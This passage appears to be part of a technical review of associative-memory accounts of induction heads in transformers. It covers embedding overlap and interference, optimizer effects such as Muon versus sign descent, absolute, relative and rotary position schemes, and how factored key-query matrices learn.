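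A real attention head can also store fewer pairs than a full matrix because its key-query matrix has limited rank. If its keys and queries have 128 dimensions each, the rank is at most 128. Nichani and colleagues give a construction for a matrix of rank $m$ that first projects the inputs onto $m$ random directions and stores about $md$ pairs. The main error term rises from $M/d^2$ to $M/(md)$, or 0.24 for 128,000 pairs, $m=128$ and $d=4096$. The standard deviation of a wrong score is then about 0.5, so some wrong scores will exceed 1 even among the few hundred tokens of a short text. A single head of this size could not match every token in the vocabulary this way. The model would have to divide the pairs among several heads, or learn embeddings and projections that are better than random.

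In the simplified model, by contrast, near-orthogonality matters less than it seems. The global-bigram memory $W_F$ links each of the 65 characters to all 65, so every reading picks up many more leaks. If the stored strengths vary independently with a standard deviation of $s$, the error in a score has a variance of about

$$s^2\left(\frac{2N}{d}+\frac{N^2}{d^2}\right)\approx 1.27\,s^2$$

for $N=65$ and $d=128$. The errors in the constructed $W_F$ would be larger than the differences it is meant to store. Yet the trained $W_F$ quickly came close to the Shakespeare frequencies.

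The likely reason is that 65 random vectors in 128 dimensions are linearly independent, meaning that no vector is a weighted sum of the others. The outer products in the gradient are then linearly independent too, so the gradient can reach zero only if every prediction error $\hat p(k|z)-p(k|z)$ is zero. Training can adjust the strengths until all the leaks cancel, so the trained matrix predicts correctly with different strengths from the constructed ones. A language model cannot cancel every leak this way, because 128,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions are never linearly independent. Even in the simplified model, the 256 position vectors have too few dimensions to be linearly independent.

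### Learning with overlapping embeddings

The calculation for $M$ pairs assumes that someone has already written them into the matrix with equal strengths. During training, the strengths change at different speeds, and an update for one token also changes the scores of every token that overlaps with it. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, describe this as a system of interacting particles. Each particle is a score $s_{ij}=v_j^\top W u_i$, and if token $x$ occurs with probability $p(x)$ and has the right answer $f(x)$, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the score by

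$$\Delta s_{ij}=\eta\sum_x p(x)\,(u_i^\top u_x)\sum_z \hat p(z|x)\;v_j^\top\big(v_{f(x)}-v_z\big).$$

With orthonormal inputs, $u_i^\top u_x$ is zero unless $x=i$, so the model learns each token independently. When embeddings overlap, training on common tokens can interfere with learning rare ones. Suppose token A makes up 90% of the data and token B 10%, and their embeddings have an overlap of 0.3. Each token has its own correct output, and the two outputs are orthogonal and start with probability ½. B's examples increase its margin, the correct output's score minus the incorrect one's, in proportion to $0.1\times\tfrac12=0.05$. A's examples decrease it in proportion to $0.9\times0.3\times\tfrac12=0.135$. The model therefore gets worse at predicting B's output at first, and recovers only once it predicts A's well enough for the updates from A to shrink.

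This happens whenever A is more common than B by a factor larger than one over their overlap. A typical overlap is 0.09 in the simplified model ($d=128$) and 0.016 in a larger model with $d=4096$, so the factor is about 11 in the first and 64 in the second. Word frequencies in ordinary text differ by far more than that, although the effects of many common tokens partly cancel because about half the overlaps are negative.

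Cabannes and colleagues found that the combination of unequal frequencies and overlapping embeddings makes training oscillate. Large steps strengthen the oscillations and can cause spikes in the loss, but they also make the model converge faster in the end. With fewer dimensions than inputs, competition can erase most of the memories. They work this case out in detail only for two dimensions and two outputs, a much smaller setting than a language model. Still, it shows that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss can fail to store a set of pairs even when the matrix has room for them. They also saw similar behaviour in small transformers.

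In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) determine how much data training needs when embeddings overlap, for a one-layer model with frozen Gaussian embeddings. Each input is a sequence of $T$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $N$. The informative token is at a random position, marked by a fixed "trigger" vector added to its key. The model has to find this token and output its partner under a fixed one-to-one mapping. Training takes three gradient steps on $n$ sequences, updating the value matrix, then the key-query matrix, then the value matrix again.

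In the version without an MLP, the model reaches nearly perfect accuracy if, up to constants and logarithms,

$$d^2\;\gtrsim\;\max\left\{N,\;\frac{N^{2/3}\,T^{8/3}}{n^{4/3}}\right\}.$$

The first term is the storage limit. The second is the additional requirement imposed by learning. It arises because attention starts out uniform, which mixes the signal from the informative token with $T-1$ others, whose overlaps can be mistaken for signal. In this version, the main source of error is that the token vectors do not average exactly to zero, which leaves a common component in every sequence. More data and more dimensions both reduce the error, so one can make up for a lack of the other. Vural and colleagues call this a multiplicative dependence on sample size, dimension and sequence length.

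| Sequence length | Training sequences | Required $d^2$ | $d$ for $N=10{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt N$ | $N\log N$ | $N$ | 100 |
| $N$ | $N\log N$ | $N^2$ | 10,000 |
| $N$ | $N^{1.5}$ | $N^{4/3}$ | 464 |

Their experiments agreed fairly well with this. For sequences of length about $N$, the measured exponent of $d^2$ fell from 2.02 to 1.42 when they increased the data from $N\log N$ to $N^{1.5}$ sequences. When they added layer normalization and trained for 16 passes over the data with Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, the required size fell close to the storage limit. The same quantities still traded off against each other, but with different exponents. Much of the extra size the formula requires therefore seems to come from training for only three steps.

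Vural and colleagues also show that methods that learn only from noisy versions of the initial attention outputs and of their outer products can fail when $n\lesssim N\min(1,T/d^2)$. This lower bound confirms that some of the trade-off comes from the statistics of the problem and not from the three-step procedure. But the bound is never much larger than $N$, and a model needs about $N\log N$ sequences just to see every token once. The bound does not settle whether long sequences need as much data or as many dimensions as the main theorem requires.

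The theorem covers part of the induction-head circuit. If the one-to-one mapping sends every token to itself, the task is copying, and the value matrix learns what $W_O^2$ has to learn. However, the model has only one layer, and the trigger vector stands in for a previous-token head that already works. The trigger vector is also the same in every sequence, so the key-query matrix has to learn only one direction, whereas in an induction head one matrix must store a separate match for every token. The theorem therefore replaces the assumptions of exact orthogonality and infinite data in one step of the memory account, but does not extend the full three-step result.

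### When the embeddings learn too

When training also changes the embeddings, memories stored earlier weaken. If both vectors of a stored pair have turned by 45 degrees in unrelated directions, reading the old memory with the new vectors recovers only $\cos^2 45^\circ$, or half, of its strength. Later updates can restore the lost strength. A more serious problem is that the model may store information in the embeddings themselves, which a list of the pairs stored in a weight matrix would not include.

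Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, show this on graphs that a model has to memorize. Their main example is the path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. A small one with two paths would be

- root – a1 – a2 – a3
- root – b1 – b2 – b3

In some training examples, the model gets a node and must output a neighbour. Together these examples cover every edge in both directions. In others, the model gets the last node of a path and must output the whole path from the root. The researchers hold out some of these paths for testing. The hardest node to predict is the first one after the root. On a test path, the model gets a3 and must output a1, although the two never appeared together in training.

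With near-orthogonal embeddings and a memory of edges, a model can answer only by chaining lookups, from a3 to a2 and from a2 to a1. On a ten-step path, it would have to learn to chain about ten lookups without feedback on the steps in between. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the difficulty should grow exponentially with path length, and in their tests models with frozen embeddings failed at such chains. Models with trainable embeddings succeeded. They were trained on the edges of graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and on only the first node of 75% of the paths, and they predicted the first node of the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy. This held for both a transformer and Mamba, a sequence model without attention.

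The trained embeddings explain why. The vectors for the last node and the first node of a path had become more similar to each other than to those of other paths. The model can thus find a1 by looking for the neighbour of the root that is most similar to a3, which takes one step. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory and contrast it with associative memory. In the simplest form of each, the score for going from node $a$ to node $b$ is

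$$\underbrace{\phi(a)^\top W\,\phi(b)}_{\text{associative}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\phi(a)^\top\phi(b)}_{\text{geometric}},$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding. In the first, the embeddings are arbitrary labels and $W$ lists the edges. In the second, the positions of the embeddings reflect the shape of the whole graph, including how close two nodes are when no edge joins them.

The obvious explanations for this geometry fit the evidence poorly. The geometry also appeared in models trained only on edges, so the path-finding examples alone do not explain it. The models had enough room for a lookup table, since their roughly 400 dimensions could store about $400^2=160{,}000$ pairs by the result of Nichani and colleagues. On small graphs, the same kind of model could memorize all the edges with its embeddings frozen. The lookup table was also no harder to find, since on a tiny path-star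 graph it formed within two gradient steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. For sparse graphs like this one, a lookup table takes up at most about twice as much information as the geometry, so compactness is a weak explanation too.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues find part of the answer in a simpler network that has only embeddings. Gradient descent on single edges aligns the embeddings with the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, which capture the graph's large-scale structure. It is still unknown why deeper models also tend to learn this solution. The geometry was less tidy in transformers than in the simple network, and the researchers conjecture that transformers mix both kinds of memory.

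This is strong evidence against pure pairwise lookup as a general account of what weights store. A memory of pairs with near-orthogonal embeddings returns almost nothing for a pair it has not stored, yet these models had information about such pairs. The result also shows that freezing the embeddings can change what a model can learn, as well as make it easier to analyze. The early lookup table fits the memory account's description of the first gradient steps, so agreement early in training does not guarantee agreement later.

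The evidence is weaker for induction heads, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not study. Their models recall a fixed graph from the weights, whereas an induction head copies from the current text. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also consider the associative view sufficient for unconnected facts, and the pairs in an induction circuit are unconnected. "Captain" is paired with "after Captain" and "Okafor" with "Okafor", and no chain leads from one pair to the next, so learning these pairs would not give the embeddings a geometric structure. Bietti and colleagues report similar observations on their own task when the embeddings are trained, though that task has only 65 characters and mostly uniform outputs.

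But the induction circuit shares its embeddings with the rest of the model. Global bigrams do form a connected graph, in which "Monday" and "Tuesday" have many of the same neighbours. If learning those bigrams moves the two embeddings together, the induction head receives queries that overlap systematically, and it could then produce near matches as well as exact ones. The memory account could still be right about which pairs are stored, but its estimate of the errors would no longer hold, because the interference formula assumes that overlaps are accidental and mostly cancel.

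### Rotated embeddings and the choice of optimizer

Theorems that assume one-hot embeddings may look even further from practice than those with random ones. For plain gradient descent, however, one-hot vectors are no more special than any other orthonormal set. Suppose that an orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates every embedding, so that $u$ becomes $Qu$ and $v$ becomes $Qv$. Each outer product in the gradient changes from $vu^\top$ to $Qvu^\top Q^\top$, so the whole gradient $G$ becomes $QGQ^\top$. If the starting matrix rotates in the same way, the trained matrix is always $QWQ^\top$, and every score stays the same:

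$$(Qv)^\top(QWQ^\top)(Qu)=v^\top W u.$$

Li, Di and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Muon Learns Facts Better* for a model with an attention layer, and also for an idealized version of Muon, a newer optimizer that replaces every nonzero singular value of an update matrix with one. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions, and a rotation doesn't change them.

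Sign descent lacks this property. It keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so its steps depend on the coordinate axes. Theorists use it as a simplified model of Adam, which divides each entry by a running estimate of its size. A two-token example shows the difference. Let one pair occur 90% of the time and another 10%, and count only the gradient terms for the right answers. With one-hot embeddings, and then with the same embeddings rotated by 45 degrees, the update directions are

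$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad QGQ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four entries of the rotated matrix are positive, so sign descent replaces each of them with 1. Reading the result at the rotated embeddings gives the following changes in strength, for a step size of one:

| Optimizer | One-hot: common pair, rare pair | Rotated: common pair, rare pair |
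|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Muon | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Sign descent | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

The embeddings are orthonormal in both cases, but sign descent treats the two pairs equally in one and ignores the rare pair in the other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, describe the same effect for larger memories. In a simulation with 100 pairs, sign descent failed to learn the rare ones. They also prove, for exactly orthogonal embeddings and data without label noise, that under gradient descent the loss on a pair falls in inverse proportion to the product of its frequency and the training time. Under Muon, the loss on all pairs falls at nearly the same exponential rate. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) extends the comparison between gradient descent and Muon to Gaussian embeddings,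 where the number of pairs can exceed the number of dimensions.

The optimizer can also change the order of learning. Li, Di and colleagues study facts such as "France, capital: Paris", which require the model to use both a subject and a relation. When there are more subjects than relations, gradient descent learns the relations first, while Muon learns both at about the same speed. Under sign descent, the order depends on the choice of orthonormal embeddings, and the model can learn subjects much later than relations, at about the same time, or first. In a more realistic test, they trained a 35-million-parameter language model on facts about 8,192 fictional people. Errors on relations were much smaller than errors on subjects under plain gradient descent, AdamW (a common variant of Adam) and Muon, so learning subjects first does not seem to be typical.

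Bietti and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, which works the same way however the axes are rotated, so their results do not depend on the choice of axes. Their conclusions are less certain to hold for models trained with Adam or Muon. The finding that rare triggers slow learning is the most doubtful, since Muon largely removes the disadvantage of rare pairs in a single memory.

The order in which the matrices are learned has firmer support. While $W_O^2$ is exactly zero, the key-query matrices have zero gradient, so none of these optimizers can train them. Once $W_O^2$ starts to grow, gradient descent moves the key-query matrices slowly at first because their gradients are still small. Sign descent and Muon take steps whose size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so they would move these matrices at full speed almost immediately. The output matrix should still be learned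 first, but the key-query matrices should follow much sooner than under gradient descent.

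## Absolute positions and the previous-token head

The simplified model gives each of the 256 positions its own frozen random vector, as it does for each token. The vectors for positions 16 and 17 are therefore no more similar than those for positions 17 and 200. This is an absolute position scheme because the vector depends on a token's place in the sequence, not on its distance from other tokens.

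A model of this kind has to store the rule "attend to the previous token" as 255 separate pairs in the first-layer key-query matrix $W_K^1$. The pairs are unrelated, so learning the one for position 16 does not help at position 192, and the head has no pairs for positions beyond the longest training sequence.

### Why late positions get weaker pairs

In the last step of the three-step theorem, gradient descent writes these pairs with unequal strengths. If $m$ is the position of the first trigger, Bietti and colleagues find that the strength of the pair for position $t$ is roughly

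$$\text{strength}_t\;\propto\;\frac1t\;P(m=t-1).$$

The probability comes from the task, since the pair for position $t$ helps only in sequences where the first trigger stands at $t-1$.

The factor $1/t$ comes from the softmax. Before the first layer has learned anything, position $t$ spreads its attention evenly over the $t$ positions up to and including itself. Raising one score by a small amount $\delta$ raises the corresponding attention weight by only about $\delta/t$. The same change therefore helps the model less at later positions, and the gradient is smaller there.

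How steeply the strengths fall depends on where triggers first appear. In the theorem, the first trigger is about equally likely to be anywhere before the last position. In the experiments, first appearances cluster near the start. The table compares the theorem's setting with a trigger that makes up one in 65 characters, placed independently of the others:

| | $t=16$ | $t=192$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
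| $1/t$ | 0.0625 | 0.0052 | 12 |
| $P(m=t-1)$, theorem | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 1 |
| $P(m=t-1)$, one character in 65 | 0.0124 | 0.0008 | 15 |
| Strength ratio, theorem | | | 12 |
| Strength ratio, one character in 65 | | | about 180 |

Even a 12-fold difference in strength has a large effect after a softmax. If the pair for position 16 has a strength of 10, position 16 gives its predecessor over 99.9% of its attention. The pair for position 192 then has a strength of 0.83, and position 192 gives its predecessor only 1.2%, compared with 0.5% if attention were spread evenly.

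The memory recall score depends only on rankings, so weak pairs lower it only when other pairs interfere. With strengths of $1/t$ and the typical overlap of 0.09, the pair for position 8 adds interference of about $0.09/8=0.011$ to a reading at position 192, where the right pair contributes only $1/192=0.005$. Several other early pairs interfere as much or more, so some wrong position almost always ranks first. This estimate applies to a single gradient step. Longer training can strengthen the late pairs, but Bietti and colleagues still found them weaker in the trained matrix.

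The other memories followed the same pattern. In $W_K^2$, the pairs for capital letters, which seldom act as triggers, were weaker. In $W_O^2$, the strengths were nearly even, as expected when outputs are uniform.

### Relative positions

In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato repeat the three-step analysis with vectors that depend on distance. When position $t$ looks back at position $s$, the key is $w_E(z_s)+r_{s-t}$, where $r_{-1}$ means "one back", $r_{-2}$ "two back", and so on. These vectors are also random and frozen. The query is the plain token embedding $w_E(z_t)$, with no position in it. The previous-token memory becomes

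$$W_K^1=\sum_{k} w_E(k)\,r_{-1}^\top ,$$

which pairs every token with "one back". The first two steps of the theorem go through as before, so the change leaves the other two memories and the assumed training order intact. In the third step, the strength of each pair is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_{t}\frac{P(m=t-1)}{t}.$$

With absolute positions, the same terms were in 255 separate pairs. Early positions still contribute most of the sum, but late positions now use the same pair and benefit equally.

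Wang and Sato trained both versions on sequences of 256 tokens. The relative model stored over 90% of the intended associations. The absolute model failed on most of those between positions 128 and 256, although its training sequences covered them. In a second test, they trained on 128 tokens and evaluated on 256:

| | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, positions up to 128 | 83% | 87% |
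| Accuracy, positions up to 256 | 79% | 90% |
| Previous-token attention score, up to 128 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Previous-token attention score, up to 256 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The second test is less fair to the absolute model because its vectors for positions 129 to 256 were never trained. Still, its accuracy fell by only four points, while its attention score fell by almost two thirds. This is probably because the induction head can use any earlier occurrence of the trigger, and one usually appears near the start. The weak late pairs matter when a trigger first appears late. A character that makes up one in 65 characters of the text is absent from the first 128 positions about 14% of the time, although Wang and Sato call such a sequence contrived.

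With the relative scheme, the previous-token head does not work on tokens that never appeared in training, because the memory pairs "one back" with each token separately and has no pair for a new one. Wang and Sato point out that the absolute version still works on these tokens, since its pairs do not involve tokens. Unlike this relative scheme, however, the absolute version does not extend the rule to new positions.

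Their claim that the head attends to the previous token with the same strength at any length is also too broad, since only the score stays constant. The softmax divides attention among more positions as the sequence grows. If all other scores are zero, the score of 10 that is enough at position 256 gives the previous token only 69% of the attention at position 10,000 and 18% at position 100,000.

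Conclusion (5), that the model stores early positions faster than late ones, is therefore not a general property of induction heads. Early positions provide most of the training signal under either scheme, but this leads to uneven strengths only when each position has its own vector. The signal would be less uneven in a long document where new names keep appearing, though the factor $1/t$ would remain.

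### Rotary positions

Current language models mostly use neither of these schemes. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes rotary position embedding as the most common choice for standard attention. It adds no position vector to anything. Instead, it divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When position $i$ attends to position $j$, the two rotations partly cancel and only the distance remains:

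$$\text{score}(i,j)=\sum_c \big(q_i^{(c)}\big)^\top \rho\big((j-i)\,g_c\big)\,k_j^{(c)} .$$

Here $\rho(\theta)$ is a rotation by the angle $\theta$, and $g_c$ is the speed of coordinate pair $c$ in radians per token. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. *WavePrune* (2026) gives a base of one million for the Qwen3 models, so their slowest pairs turn by roughly a millionth of a radian per token. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring positions well but are unreliable over long distances.

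Rotary positions share with Wang and Sato's scheme the dependence on distance alone. But there is no vector $r_{-1}$ for a matrix to store, so their theorem does not carry over directly. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, show how a previous-token head can work without one. Give every token the same key $\psi$, and give every token the same query, which is $\psi$ turned back by one step. The score at distance $\Delta$ is then

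$$\sum_c \big\|\psi^{(c)}\big\|^2\cos\!\big(g_c(\Delta-1)\big),$$

which is largest at $\Delta=1$. Making $\psi$ longer sharpens the attention as much as one likes, up to any fixed sequence length. The following scores, as shares of the maximum, are for a head with 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000:

| Distance back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest pair only | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.96 |
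| Eight fastest pairs, equally weighted | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.27 | −0.36 |

A single pair rotates almost full circle in six tokens, so the head would give the token seven back nearly the same score as the previous token. Combining pairs that rotate at different speeds removes this false match, but it also narrows the gap between the previous token's score and those of its nearest neighbours.

Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma 7B, a Google language model, that closely resemble this construction. The model as a whole relied mostly on the slow pairs, but two heads in its first layer stood out for using the fastest ones. One attended to the previous token and the other to the current token.

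This head stores one relation where the simplified model stores 255, so it has no separate late pairs that could stay weak. Whether it also handles new tokens depends on how the model produces the same $\psi$ for all of them. If token vectors share a common component, the key and query matrices can get $\psi$ from it, and the head works for any token that has that component. Independent random embeddings share almost nothing, so the matrices would have to link each token to $\psi$ separately, which brings back Wang and Sato's problem with unseen tokens. In this respect, the frozen random embeddings may make the task harder than it is in a language model.

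Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, looks for traces of the position scheme in the key-query matrices of seven language models. Li measures the share of a matrix's eigenvalues that is imaginary, which indicates how much the matrix rotates vectors. Li then ranks the heads within each model by this share and takes the median rank of the five strongest previous-token heads. This median was between the 79th and 89th percentile in the three rotary models, and between the 14th and 23rd in three models with learned absolute positions. It was at the 26th percentile in BLOOM-1b1, which uses ALiBi, a scheme that lowers each attention score in proportion to distance without using the key-query matrix.

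The rotary models also rely on the rotation. Li removed the part of it that distinguishes "before" from "after", one head at a time. In each model, the removal did the most damage in one of the two strongest previous-token heads, where it multiplied the loss on repeated random text by two to four. Removing it from most other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect, probably because several heads share the job. Small models that Li trained with the same part suppressed still formed the circuit, but took about 1.4 times as many steps.

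The results for absolute positions cast doubt on the simplified model even in the setting it was built for. The constructed memory links position 16 to 15 but not 15 to 16, whereas Li describes the strongest previous-token heads of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B as closer to symmetric. Such a head could match nearby positions in both directions, with the causal mask, which hides later tokens, ruling out the wrong one. This requires neighbouring positions to have related vectors, which can arise through training but not when the vectors are frozen at random values. In small models with absolute positions, the one-way solution formed first, and a penalty that forced the matrix to be symmetric made learning take 2.9 times as long. The memory account may therefore be a better description of the solution small models find quickly than of the one large models end up with. But eigenvalues only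 summarise a matrix, and removing the one-way part from GPT-2's main previous-token head still raised the model's loss on repeated text by about half.

Rotary positions do not always make the circuit easier to learn. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer models to label an item after seeing eight labelled examples. Switching from absolute to rotary positions lowered accuracy on new classes and made both the previous-token head and the induction head less clearly defined. They suggest that rotations mark the previous position less distinctly than separate position vectors do.

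This is compatible with Wang and Sato's results because the sequences differ so much in length. Eight examples and a query fill only 17 positions, and the previous-token head matters only at the eight that hold labels. A model with absolute positions therefore needs only eight pairs, all early, where the factor $1/t$ does little harm. Li's small models also formed the circuit sooner with absolute positions, after 600 steps compared with about 940 for rotary ones. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the gap was widest on simple data, and sufficiently varied training data compensated for it.

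## Freezing and merging weight matrices

A standard attention head has four trainable matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. In the simplified model, each head has only one or two trainable matrices, and in the three-step theorem, only one matrix in the whole model changes at a time.

| Restriction | What it gives the analysis | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed to the identity | Each step on a key-query matrix adds outer products of known vectors | Two factors that learn together, and the limited rank of a real head |
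| $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$ and $W_V^2$ frozen at random values | The tags never change, so a stored pair stays valid | Heads that learn what to write |
| Matrices trained in turn | Each gradient is computed with everything else constant | Feedback and competition between parts of the model |

Fixing the queries does not limit what a full-size head can express. Attention scores depend only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Multiplying both matrices by the same orthogonal matrix $R$ leaves that product unchanged, since $(RW_Q)^\top(RW_K)=W_Q^\top W_K$, so neither matrix is meaningful on its own. Bietti and colleagues fix one of them to remove this redundancy, but acknowledge that this changes the gradient dynamics.

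Ordinary training also starts the value matrices at random values, so freezing them only adds the assumption that they stay there. A random matrix already supplies usable tags. With these matrices frozen, the model is still nonlinear in its parameters, because its output depends on products of trained matrices inside a softmax.

Training the matrices one at a time is the biggest simplification. Learning $W_O^2$ with the key-query matrices fixed is a convex problem and needs little data. Bietti and colleagues found that a one-step estimate picks up the right pairs from tens of thousands of tokens. The second step, learning $W_K^2$, is harder to justify. Their bound puts the signal for a correct pair at the order of $1/T$ and the error at up to the order of $T/N$, so it guarantees the right ranking only if the vocabulary size $N$ is much larger than $T^2$. In the experiments, $N$ is 65 and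 $T^2$ is 65,536. They call the bound crude, and training succeeded without meeting this condition, so the theorem explains less of that success than it seems to.

The model also predicts badly until the last step. After two steps, the induction head attends to every position from the first trigger onwards, because they all contain some of the trigger's tag. The most likely prediction is then the trigger itself, which is usually wrong.

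### Storing the same pairs in two factors

In an appendix, Bietti and colleagues argue that a product of two matrices can hold the same memory as one. Take pairs of nearly orthonormal vectors $(x_i, y_i)$ and two random matrices, $U_0$ of size $d\times d'$ and $V_0$ of size $d'\times d$, whose entries have variance $1/d$. The inner dimension $d'$ can be smaller than $d$, as it is in a real attention head. One gradient step on each factor gives matrices of the form

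$$U=U_0+\sum_i y_i\,(V_0x_i)^\top,\qquad V=V_0+\sum_i (U_0^\top y_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

Each factor is now an associative memory. $V$ links every input to a compressed version of its output, and $U$ links a compressed version of every input to its output. Multiplying them gives four parts, which contribute as follows to the score $y_k^\top UV x_l$:

| Part of the product | Right partner ($k=l$) | Wrong partner |
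|---|---|---|
| Random start of $U$ times random start of $V$ | about 0 | about 0 |
| Update of $U$ times random start of $V$ | $d'/d$ | about 0 |
| Random start of $U$ times update of $V$ | $d'/d$ | about 0 |
| Update of $U$ times update of $V$ | about 0 | about 0 |

The right partner scores $2d'/d$ in total, so multiplying the product by $d/(2d')$ restores a strength of one.

The other entries get closer to zero as $d'$ grows, because compressed vectors overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d'}$. At the size of the simplified model, with $d=d'=128$ and 65 pairs, the standard deviation of a wrong score rises only from 0.14 to about 0.18. With 128,000 pairs, 4,096 dimensions and $d'=128$, it is about 1.5, which is larger than the right score. Nearly all of this error comes from the product of the two updates, where every combination of two stored pairs adds a little error. Making the updates about a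 fifth as large, relative to the random start, reduces the error to about half the right score. That is close to the estimate for the best random construction of this rank, so two factors can store about as much as the rank of the head allows if the step is the right size.

### Why two factors learn differently

The argument shows that a product of two factors can store the pairs, and that a first step from a random start writes them. It does not follow that training two factors takes the same path as training one matrix. If $G$ is the gradient on the merged matrix $W=W_Q^\top W_K$, a small step of size $\eta$ on both factors changes their product by

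$$\Delta W\approx-\eta\,\big(W_Q^\top W_Q\,G+G\,W_K^\top W_K\big).$$

If $W_Q$ is fixed to the identity and only $W_K$ is trained, a gradient step changes the merged matrix by exactly $-\eta G$. If both matrices are trained from random initialization, $W_Q^\top W_Q$ and $W_K^\top W_K$ act roughly like multiples of the identity at first, so early training is much like the merged case. But as the matrices store pairs, these products grow in the directions of those pairs, and the pairs that are already strongest are learned fastest.

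A single pair shows how much this can matter. Let its strength be $a$ and let the loss push it upwards with force $g$. In a merged matrix, $a$ grows at the rate $g$. If $a=qk$ is the product of two equal factors, it grows at the rate $2ag$, so a pair that starts small grows exponentially. Now compare two pairs whose forces are 1 and 0.5 and stay constant:

| Parametrization | Strength of the weaker pair when the stronger reaches 1 |
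|---|---|
| Merged, starting at 0 | 0.5 |
| Two factors, starting at 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Two factors, starting at 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The order of learning is the same in all three rows, but the gap widens as the starting values shrink. In the simplified model, pairs for rare triggers and late positions are weaker, and plain gradient descent on separate factors should therefore exaggerate this unevenness. If both factors start at exactly zero, they never change, because each one's gradient is multiplied by the other. A theorem that starts a merged matrix at zero thus has no direct counterpart for an ordinary head.

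Muşat and colleagues (2025) trained all the matrices of a two-layer, attention-only model together, keeping the query, key, value and output matrices separate. The task was the same label recall as in their proof on the order of learning, with eight item-label pairs per sequence. They trained with AdamW for 300 steps, using 512 new sequences per step. They then multiplied the matrices together and expressed the products in terms of the token and position embeddings. Each product had one dominant pattern. The first layer linked each position to the one before, the second linked each token to the same token as retrieved by the first layer, and the output matrix linked each retrieved token to itself as a prediction. Apart from some noise, these patterns are the three memories of the induction circuit.

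So the circuit does not depend on merging the queries and keys, or on training the matrices in turn. However, the run is a weak test of storage. Interference was tiny because there were only 32 tokens and 32 positions in 2,048 dimensions, and the rank limit never applied because the heads were as wide as the residual stream.

### Training everything on the trigger task

Bietti and colleagues ran a similar check on their own task. They trained every parameter, including the embeddings, replaced the linear matrix $W_F$ with a two-layer ReLU MLP, and added layer normalization before each block. They report, without giving numbers, that the loss, the accuracy on output tokens and the recall scores were similar to those of the simplified model, and they conclude that the model still identifies the same associations.

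This run is the most direct evidence that the simplifications do not create the result. But it changes several things at once, so two effects that cancel would go unnoticed. It also shows only that the restrictions are harmless on one synthetic task. They may not be harmless on text, where the vocabulary is much larger and memorizing common phrases improves prediction.

### From thousands of weights to nineteen numbers

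The same 2025 paper by Muşat and colleagues gives a proof in which all the trainable matrices are updated together, but it simplifies the rest of the architecture. Each head has one merged key-query matrix and no value or output matrix, and each layer appends its result to the residual vector instead of adding it, so the results don't overlap. With vectors of $D$ dimensions, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 for $D=32$. Throughout training, however, 19 numbers describe all of these weights: 3 for the first layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output.

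The proof uses symmetry. Every sequence draws new random vectors for its items and labels, from a distribution that is the same in every direction. Rotating all of these vectors together doesn't change the distribution, and therefore doesn't change the population gradient. The only matrices that every such rotation leaves unchanged are multiples of the identity. For positions, multiples of the fixed matrix that links each item's position to its label's are also unchanged. The weights start at zero, which fits this pattern, and every later step preserves it.

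This is still an associative memory, though it may not look like one. If the vectors $e_k$ are orthonormal and span the space, then

$$\alpha\sum_k e_ke_k^\top=\alpha I,$$

so a multiple of the identity is a memory that pairs every token with itself at the same strength $\alpha$. The separate strengths for common and rare tokens have collapsed into one number because the data treat all tokens alike. The proof does away with training in turn, but at the price of a symmetry that no natural vocabulary has.

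In experiments, only 3 of the 19 numbers grew large, and they were the strengths of the three steps of the induction circuit. Training those three alone gave almost the same curves, with the circuit forming slightly sooner. The theorem on the order of learning applies to this reduced model. Write $\gamma$ for the output strength, $\beta$ for the second-layer key-query strength and $\alpha$ for the first-layer one. While $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small and the number of pairs $n$ is large, the equations simplify to

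$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt}\approx\frac{1-\gamma}{n},\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{e^{\alpha}\gamma}{2n^2},\qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx\beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}.$$

The last equation gives $\alpha\approx\beta^2/2$, so the two key-query strengths grow together. With $n=100$, $\gamma$ reaches one half after about 70 units of time, $\beta$ after about 10,000 and $\alpha$ after about 17,000. In the three-step theorem, each layer finishes training before the next starts. This describes the gap between the output matrix and the other two fairly well, but it describes the key-query matrices poorly because their training overlaps.

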